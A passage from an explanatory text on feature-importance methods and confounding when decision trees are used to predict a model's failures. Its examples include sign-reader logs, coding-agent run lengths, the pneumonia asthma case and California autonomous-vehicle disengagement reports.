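| Bootstrap frequency | How often would a similar log lead to a split on rain? | About 72% |
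| Range over near-equal trees | How little or how much can a good tree rely on rain? | 0 to 0.0014 |

*Conditional permutation*, which Strobl and colleagues proposed in 2008, shuffles a feature only among cases with similar values of its correlated features. Here that means shuffling rain separately among the answers with fast wipers and the answers without. It was raining for 90% of the answers with fast wipers, so most of them keep the same value, and rain's score drops to a tenth of its score under ordinary permutation. The method produces few impossible combinations, so the predictor rarely has to extrapolate.

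Rain gets a lower score even though it is the only feature the tree uses. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) caution in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that moving from ordinary to conditional permutation changes what the score means. Conditional permutation also requires an estimate of how each feature depends on the others, and Gregorutti and colleagues consider it too demanding for problems with several hundred features.

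*Refitting* means training a new predictor without the feature and measuring how much accuracy falls. This is the right test for deciding whether to pay for a sensor. A variant shuffles the feature before training, which makes it useless but keeps the number of features the same. Because the new predictor learns from the altered data, it never has to handle combinations it hasn't seen. Both methods require training a new predictor for every feature.

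In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, conditional permutation and both forms of refitting ranked features in the same order and gave correlated features lower scores. On a public log of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features, the choice of method changed the ranking noticeably. Temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when the researchers shuffled it and trained a new forest, probably because features such as the season carry much of the same information. Hooker and Mentch warn that someone choosing features by ordinary permutation might have kept temperature instead of the year and ended up with a worse model.

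Refitting without one feature at a time can hide the importance of a group of correlated features. In the earlier example, two features each have a covariance of 0.9 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Removing either one raises the squared error by only 0.04, but removing both raises it by 0.85. An analyst who discarded both because each had a low score would lose all the predictive power the two features provide.

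*Grouping* deals with this by removing or shuffling correlated features together. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features and then retrain, and they note that the joint score can't be calculated from the individual ones. Grouping shows whether wet weather matters for predicting the sign reader's failures, but not whether rain or wipers matter more. The log often can't support a more specific conclusion. Someone also has to choose the groups, using knowledge of the system or the correlations.

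*Bootstrap frequencies* measure instability directly. The analyst draws many samples from the log with replacement, grows a tree on each and counts how often each feature appears. For the sign reader, about 72% of the trees would use rain and about 28% would use wipers, which represents the two features much more fairly than a single tree that uses only rain. Gregorutti and colleagues describe combining the selections from many such samples as a popular way to get a more stable set of features.

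Similar inputs also lower each other's frequencies. If the log had five similar measures of wet weather, each might appear in only a fifth of the trees, and none would look reliable. Counting the trees that use at least one of the five avoids this. Resampling can't correct a fault in the log itself. If the rain sensor failed every night, all the samples would contain the same gap.

The last method is *model class reliance*, from work by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici that Hooker and Mentch cite. It considers every model of a given type whose loss is close to the lowest achievable, rather than only the best-scoring one, and finds the smallest and largest importance that a feature has in any of them. If the smallest value is well above 0, every good model of that type relies on the feature. If the range runs from 0 to a high value, the feature is useful but replaceable.

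Finding the range is easy with two candidate trees, but a large class of models may contain too many of nearly equal accuracy to check one by one. The range for rain starts at 0, because the tree that splits on wipers is almost as accurate and doesn't use rain. The range for wipers also starts at 0, because the tree that splits on rain doesn't use wipers. For the two features together, the smallest value is about 0.0014, so a good one-split tree can leave out either feature but not both.

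## Confounding: rules that predict failure without explaining it

The log recorded both rain and fast wipers, so the tree could use either to predict failure. If the log omits the factor that makes the model fail, the tree will use a recorded feature that tends to occur with that factor. The missing factor is then a confounder, and an engineer who acts on the rule may fix the wrong thing.

### Night driving and worn signs

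Suppose another sign reader has a log of 10,000 answers. The signs in the city's warehouse district are worn, and the model misreads 10% of them. It misreads 1% of signs everywhere else. Darkness makes no difference in either place, but cars visit the warehouses mostly at night and the rest of the city mostly by day:

| | Worn signs | Other signs | All signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 80 failures in 800 (10%) | 2 in 200 (1%) | 82 in 1,000 (8.2%) |
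| Day | 100 in 1,000 (10%) | 80 in 8,000 (1%) | 180 in 9,000 (2.0%) |

If the log records the time but not the district, a tree will split on night. The rule looks useful because answers fail four times as often at night as by day, and 31% of all failures happen at night. Held-out cases from the same routes would confirm these figures. But if the owner fitted brighter headlights, the failure rate at night would still be 8.2%, because darkness doesn't cause the failures.

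Recording the district would change the tree. A first split on district lowers Gini impurity by 0.0024, compared with 0.0007 for night, and splitting on night after district does not lower it further. The rule "worn signs" has a precision of 10% and a recall of 69%, so it is also the better warning.

The night rule stops working if the routes change. If the warehouses ended their night deliveries and the night cars drove only in the rest of the city, their 1,000 answers would contain about ten failures, a rate of 1%, half the daytime rate. The share of answers given at night would still be 10%, so an operator who monitored only the recorded features would see no change. The operator might conclude from the lower failure rate that the model had become better at reading signs in the dark.

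### Why failed runs look longer

Coding agents provide a real example. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on 500 tasks, each requiring a fix for a real bug in a Python project. Each agent combines a language model with a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and organises its steps. Nearly every agent attempted every task, but only once.

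Earlier studies reported that failed runs take more steps than successful ones, which suggests a simple threshold rule, such as stopping any run that passes 60 steps. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112% on average. But all 19 also took more steps on harder tasks, where failure is more likely. Task difficulty could therefore explain why failed runs are longer.

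Comparing different agents on the same task controls for the task's difficulty. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the relation between run length and failure reversed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 263 of the tasks.

This doesn't show that longer runs are better, because the comparison leaves differences between agents uncontrolled. A strong agent may solve more tasks and also take more steps, for instance because it tests its work. An invented example shows that both patterns can appear even when length has no relation to success for a given agent on a given task. Each agent makes ten attempts at each task and always takes the same number of steps on it:

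| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 30 steps, 9 successes | 60 steps, 5 successes |
| Weak agent | 20 steps, 5 successes | 40 steps, 1 success |

The average lengths depend on what the analyst holds fixed:

| Runs compared | Average steps, failed runs | Average steps, successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, both tasks | 55.0 | 40.7 |
| Weak agent, both tasks | 32.9 | 23.3 |
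| Easy task, both agents | 21.7 | 26.4 |
| Hard task, both agents | 47.1 | 56.7 |

Failed runs look longer than successful ones when the comparison is between runs by the same agent, but shorter when it is between runs on the same task. Separating the effects of task difficulty and agent ability requires repeated runs of the same agent on the same task, which this data set does not have. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that run length reflects both, and advise against using it alone to detect failures.

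Run length can also be a result of failure. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed agent runs on command-line tasks. Annotators marked three events in each run: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point of no recovery and about 16 for the first visible sign. Any steps the agent takes after the point of no recovery lengthen the run but can't have caused the failure. The annotators worked backwards from complete runs, so the point of no recovery means only that the agent did not recover, not that recovery was impossible.

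Mehtiyev and Assunção consider an agent's behaviour a more reliable signal than length. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (rank correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of their steps testing (0.50). Agents that made more edits in their first ten steps solved fewer (−0.78). The researchers suggest that a monitor could flag runs that start editing too early.

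These correlations compare 19 agents with one another, so the language model's ability could again be the confounder. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that each agent behaves much the same way on every task. For example, one agent edits immediately, while another waits until about its ninth step. An alarm triggered by early editing would therefore mostly identify which agent is running and do little to separate that agent's failures from its successes. The correlations also don't show that making a weak agent read more code before editing would help it. One agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing.

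Some causes of failure were missing from the recorded features. Every agent failed 12 tasks that needed only a small change to one file. The researchers compared these with 25 similarly small tasks that every agent solved, using 90 features such as the length of the bug report and the number of tests. Five features differed at the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce four or five. Reading the best attempts at the 12 failed tasks revealed a problem that none of the features measured. The agent found the right file in all 12, but in ten it misjudged where or how far to change the program, often treating a symptom instead of the underlying fault.

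### Care that hides the risk

Confounding is more dangerous when people act on a rule in a way that removes the reason it worked. The best-known example comes from a 1990s project reported by Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues in *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality* (1997). The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

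*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals considered pneumonia patients with asthma so high-risk that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and this treatment lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

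Suppose 15% of asthma patients would die with ordinary care and 6% with intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. If the hospital gives all its asthma patients intensive care, its records show only the 6% and 11% rates. A model trained on those records correctly predicts that asthma patients will do better than others, provided hospitals keep treating them the same way. If a hospital used the prediction to send asthma patients home, it would withdraw the care that had kept their death rate low.

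A neural network was the most accurate model in the project, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers decided against using the network on patients because it might have learned the asthma rule, and others like it, without anyone noticing. They had seen the asthma rule because another of their methods produced readable rules. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on the same data and found the asthma effect again. An expert can delete such an effect from a readable model, but that doesn't show what would happen to asthma patients without intensive care.

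Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) found a related problem in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. They trained a random forest to predict diabetes risk, then extracted a decision tree that imitated it. The tree revealed a causal problem in the forest, and a physician confirmed it. As with any imitation tree, recognising the problem took outside knowledge, in this case medical.

Medical records are prone to confounding because many entries depend on what doctors did. For example, a recorded diagnosis of high cholesterol means that the patient has the condition, but also that someone tested for it and probably started treatment. The tree has a single feature for the condition, the test and the treatment, so a split on that feature can't separate their effects.

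A failure log can mislead in the same way as the data behind the pneumonia and diabetes models, although those models predict illness rather than another model's errors. Suppose the first sign reader's operator starts sending answers given in dark, rainy conditions to a person, who corrects 80% of the failures. If the log records only the final answer, the leaf's recorded failure rate falls from 30% to 6%, close to the 5% for rain in daylight. A tree trained on the new log would no longer treat dark, rainy conditions as unusually risky, and an operator who relied on it might stop the checks.

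### Reports that list only disengagements

A log can also mislead because of which cases it contains. From 2014, California required companies testing automated vehicles to report each *disengagement*, when the vehicle left automated mode because its system gave up control or the test driver took over. Researchers have used these reports to look for the causes of failure. Wang and Li's *Exploring causes and effects of automated vehicle disengagement* (2019), for example, used statistical models and classification trees. Zhang, Yang and Zhou report in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) that this study found that lacking a certain number of sensors significantly induced disengagements.

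The word "induced" is too strong for such data. A company chooses its sensors, software, test routes and instructions to drivers, and any of these could affect how often a car disengages. If each company uses much the same sensors on all its cars, a split on the number of sensors partly separates one group of companies from another. The split could then reflect differences in the companies' software, which adding a sensor to a car would not change.

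The reports also omit ordinary driving. Companies filed their mileage separately, and each disengagement report covers one event, giving its date, place and cause, and who started it. A tree trained only on these reports has no successes to compare with the failures. It can predict what kind of disengagement occurred, but not how likely a disengagement is under given conditions.

*Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) analysed about 39,000 disengagements, mostly from 2019 to 2022, and found that 82% happened on streets and 18% on highways. If the cars also drove 82% of their miles on streets, the two kinds of road would have the same disengagement rate. The paper gives mileage by year and by company, but not by type of road, so its figures don't show which was riskier.

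Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, instead compared disengagements with one another. They found that the automated system was less likely to be the one that started a disengagement on streets than on freeways. This may sound as though the system copes better on streets, but the opposite could be true, as these invented numbers show:

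| | Freeways | Streets |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Disengagements started by the system | 5 | 10 |
| Disengagements started by the driver | 5 | 40 |
| Share started by the system | 50% | 20% |

In this case, the system gives up control twice as often per mile on streets. It accounts for a smaller share of disengagements there only because drivers take over much more often.

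Analyzing only disengagements can even create an association between two unrelated factors. Suppose a sensor fault occurs in 10% of driving hours and traffic is heavy in 10%, independently of each other. A fault always causes a disengagement, and drivers always take over in heavy traffic. In 1,000 hours, 90 will have only a fault, 90 only heavy traffic and 10 both, so the reports will cover 190 hours. A fault occurs in 10% of the 100 reported hours with heavy traffic and in all 90 without it. A tree trained on the reports would learn to predict a sensor fault whenever traffic is light, although faults are equally common in light and heavy traffic. This is *collider bias*, which arises when analysts select cases by a common effect of two factors, here disengagement.

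A disengagement isn't necessarily a failure either. Test drivers initiated more than 80% of the disengagements that Zhang and colleagues studied, and 77% of those in the newer analysis. Some drivers took over as a precaution, when the car might have managed on its own. And if neither the driver nor the system detected an error, there was no disengagement to report.

The recorded causes are also less reliable than they look. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to extract causes from company descriptions such as "Planner not ready", and attributed over 75% of disengagements to the automated system itself. In the newer analysis, the categories for planning, control, perception, and hardware and software add up to only 45%. Another 39% fall under "operator takeover", which identifies who acted but not why. The two studies cover different years and use different categories. Zhang and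 colleagues also excluded very short descriptions and all reports from Uber and from Apple, which accounts for 20% of the newer data. Any extraction method can recover only what a company believed, or chose to write, about the cause.

California has since stopped collecting the disengagement reports. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. However, Baş Kaman and Yücel (2025) cite a study of 1,758 disengagements that found strong links with accidents, though busy roads could cause both.

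Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* dates the new rules to 28 April 2026. These rules require different data. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists system failures, hard braking, stranded vehicles and miles travelled. An analyst can use the mileage to calculate an overall failure rate, but would also need to know how many miles the cars drove in rain or darkness to calculate a rate for those conditions.

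### Spurious and overemphasised features

Even a complete log of successes and failures can leave the cause ambiguous. Singla and colleagues, whose Barlow system finds image features related to a classifier's errors, distinguish two reasons why a classifier might fail when a feature is missing. A *spurious* feature often appears with a class but isn't essential to it. Food often appears on plates, but an empty plate is still a plate. An *overemphasised* feature does belong to the class, but the classifier relies on it too much. They give the example of a purse's buckle. When no buckle is visible, a classifier should still recognise the purse by its other features.

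Singla and colleagues suggest correcting for a spurious feature by adding training images without it, such as Rhodesian Ridgebacks with no collar. If the classifier instead overemphasises a feature, they suggest hiding that feature in some training images so that the classifier has to learn other features.

A tree can't distinguish a feature that is causally related to a class from one that is only correlated with it, because it would split on either in the same way. It uses only the strength of each feature and whether the classifier was wrong. If the error rate were 42% for purses without a buckle and 21% for purses with one, and the same for plates without and with food, the trees and their scores would be identical. The difference lies in what purses and plates are, which the log does not record. The distinction can be hard to apply even for researchers. Singla and colleagues introduce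 the buckle as causally related to purses, then describe it in their results as "correlated, not causal".

It is also possible that the classifier doesn't use the buckle at all. Barlow takes its features from a separate neural network, and Singla and colleagues note that the classifier under study may not represent them. Perhaps purses with visible buckles tend to appear in close-up, while those without are small and partly hidden. The purse's size in the image would then be a confounder, and neither hiding buckles nor adding images of purses without them would address the cause.

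Singla and colleagues asked 14 practitioners whether each feature was necessary for the task or spurious. Participants often answered confidently. One recognised a signal for seat belts as a "hair detector" that the model should not use. Participants can judge that hair is not part of a seat belt, but showing that hair affected the classifier's answers would require editing it out of the images and running the classifier again.

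### Comparing like with like

The simplest remedy is *stratification*, which means comparing cases only within groups that share the same value of the suspected confounder. In the log with worn signs, this means comparing night with day separately in each district. To get a single figure, the analyst averages the differences, weighting each group by its share of all cases:

Σ *P*(*z*) × [*P*(failure | night, *z*) − *P*(failure | day, *z*)]

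where *z* is the district and *P*(*z*) is its share of answers. The difference is zero in both districts, so the average is 0.18 × 0 + 0.82 × 0, or 0. Without stratification, night appears to add 6.2 percentage points to the failure rate.

This works only if the log records every important confounder, and records it accurately. Suppose the log includes the district but gets it wrong for a random 20% of answers. The failure rates would be:

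| | Logged as worn signs | Logged as other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| Day | 4.0% | 1.3% |

Night now seems to make failure more likely in both groups, although it still has no effect. Many of the answers logged under "other signs" at night actually come from the worn district, while few of those logged there by day do. An analyst who controlled for the logged district could easily conclude that darkness causes failures.

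Each group also needs cases of both kinds. If cars visited the warehouses only at night, we could not tell from the log how well the model reads worn signs by day. The pneumonia data nearly had this problem because so few asthma patients received ordinary care.

The analyst also shouldn't stratify by every feature in the log. Suppose darkness causes failures by lowering the contrast of the image. Night and day images with the same contrast would then have the same failure rate, and darkness would seem harmless. Darkness causes failures through contrast, so contrast is not a confounder. A log of features and outcomes doesn't show whether a feature is a confounder or a step between cause and failure, so the analyst has to know how the system works.

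### Trees that estimate effects

Athey and Imbens adapted CART to causal questions in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2016). Their *causal tree* splits the data into groups that differ in the effect of some change, called the treatment, whereas an error tree splits it into groups that differ in failure rate. In each leaf, the estimated effect is the failure rate with the treatment minus the failure rate without it.

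Suppose the owner of a fleet fits new headlights to a random half of the cars and finds these failure rates:

| Conditions | Old headlights | New headlights | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark and rainy | 30% | 29% | 1 point |
| Dark and dry | 6% | 2% | 4 points |
| Light | 1% | 1% | 0 points |

An error tree would rank dark, rainy conditions as the worst, but a causal tree would single out dark, dry conditions, because the headlights prevent the most failures per answer there. A repair that works can therefore prevent fewer failures per answer in the leaf with the highest error rate than in other leaves.

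CART can check its predictions against recorded outcomes, but no log contains the true effect for a single case, since each car has either old or new headlights at any one time. Athey and Imbens therefore choose splits by the estimated effects, allowing for their uncertainty. They also use one part of the data to grow the tree and another to estimate the effects in its leaves, which they call *honest* estimation. This separation prevents the search for splits from exaggerating the effects, much as held-out cases do for an error tree.

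Honest estimation doesn't remove confounding. The leaf estimates are causal only if the treatment was assigned at random, or as good as random among cases with the same recorded features. If "night" were the treatment in the log without districts, a causal tree would estimate that darkness adds 6.2 points, with no more justification than the ordinary tree. The analyst also has to name the treatment in advance, so the method can estimate where new headlights help but doesn't search for the causes of failures.

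Rare failures make the estimates imprecise. Suppose a leaf has 1,000 cases with the new headlights and 1,000 without, and the failure rate falls from 2% to 1%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from just below 0 to about 2 percentage points, so even halving the failure rate may be hard to distinguish from no effect. Splitting the data in two for honest estimation widens the interval further.

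### Changing the suspected factor

A more direct test is to change one factor and keep everything else the same. Engineers could photograph the same 500 signs by day and by night, then run the model on both sets. Each sign is equally worn in both photographs, so wear can't explain any difference in failure rate. The engineers could then replace some of the worn signs with new ones and photograph those spots again. In the invented city, the first test would show no effect, and in the second the failure rate would fall from 10% to about 1%.

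*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) applies this idea to language models that solve reasoning problems. A language model groups similar problems, then compares wrong solutions with reference solutions to suggest *failure modes*, conditions that make a wrong answer more likely. To test a failure mode, the method adds it to problems that the tested model solved and removes it from problems that the model failed, recalculating the right answer where necessary. It also tests combinations of failure modes and uses Shapley values to divide the effect on accuracy among them.

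Suppose a model solves 90% of problems that have neither of two failure modes, A and B, 60% of those with only A, 80% of those with only B, and 30% of those with both. Adding A lowers accuracy by 30 points if B is absent and by 50 if B is present, so A's Shapley value is the average, 40 points. For B, the drops are 10 and 30 points, so its value is 20 points. The two values add up to the full fall from 90% to 30%. The number of combinations doubles with each extra failure mode, so Yang uses only five per group, which gives 32 combinations.

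In one group of school maths problems, "area calculation" had the largest value, 0.37. In a group of programming problems with loops and recursion, "unconditional update" had the largest, 0.27. Yang repeated the analysis on random samples of between 5 and 40 problems. The selected failure modes were fairly consistent, with an average overlap of at least 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1 (two lists of five that share four items score 0.67). Their order was less consistent. With 40 problems, the rank correlations between repetitions averaged 0.33 to 0.44, so only about two thirds to three quarters of pairs kept the same order. The results are therefore more useful for listing possible causes than for ranking them by importance.

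These values are causal only if each edit changes nothing except the failure mode, which is hard to guarantee in text. For example, Yang's method may simplify a failed problem to remove a failure mode, and the simpler problem may be easier for other reasons. Some of the failure modes, such as "logical consistency errors", also describe mistakes in the reasoning rather than conditions in the problem, so finding that they lead to wrong answers does little to explain what caused the mistakes.

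Edited images can also be confounded. If someone erases a buckle and leaves a smudge, the classifier may respond to the smudge rather than the missing buckle. One check is to make an equally large edit to an irrelevant part of the image and see whether it has the same effect. Simulators avoid smudges, but something that causes failures in simulated rain may matter less in real rain.

For some factors, existing data come close to a controlled test. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the same language models in different frameworks. Switching framework changed the share of solved tasks by 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 3.8 points with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. Because each model was held fixed, its ability can't confound the comparison. But frameworks differ in their tools as well as their instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which part made the difference.

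### When a warning needs no cause

Controlled tests cost money, and an operator might reasonably object that a warning can be useful without explaining what causes the failure. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) make the general case in *Prediction Policy Problems*. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but to decide whether to carry an umbrella, they only need to know whether rain is likely.

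A rule can help choose which answers a person should check even if it doesn't identify the cause of failure. A person who checks 1,000 answers flagged by the night rule will find 82 failures on average, compared with 26 for answers picked at random, even though darkness causes none of the failures. Spurious features can be similarly useful. Singla and colleagues point out that stopping a model from using food to recognise plates will often lower its measured accuracy.

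A rule can predict failure without naming the cause as long as the relation between its condition and the cause stays the same. For the night rule, the routes and the worn signs must stay the same. An operator who doesn't know why a rule works can't tell which changes would break it, so the rule needs more frequent checks on fresh labels. A rule that names the cause tends to last longer. A rule based on worn signs would still work after any change of route, and would stop applying only when the city replaced the signs and the rule was no longer needed.

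Acting on the warning must also leave that relation intact. Checking the model's answer afterward does not change how it classifies the sign, but sending asthma patients home would have changed the treatment that kept their risk low. Once people use a rule to decide whom to treat, which agent to run or where to drive, its past accuracy is no longer a reliable guide to its future accuracy.

The reply fails completely when someone uses the rule to choose a repair. Buying headlights because of the night rule is a rain dance.

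Even an operator who only wants warnings should log the deployed model's original answer, the corrected answer, and whether a person intervened. Otherwise, errors that people corrected after a warning won't appear in the log as failures, and the most dangerous conditions will look safe the next time someone trains a tree. If a warning stops the model from answering, the operator can run the model in the background on a sample of those cases and compare its answers with the person's.
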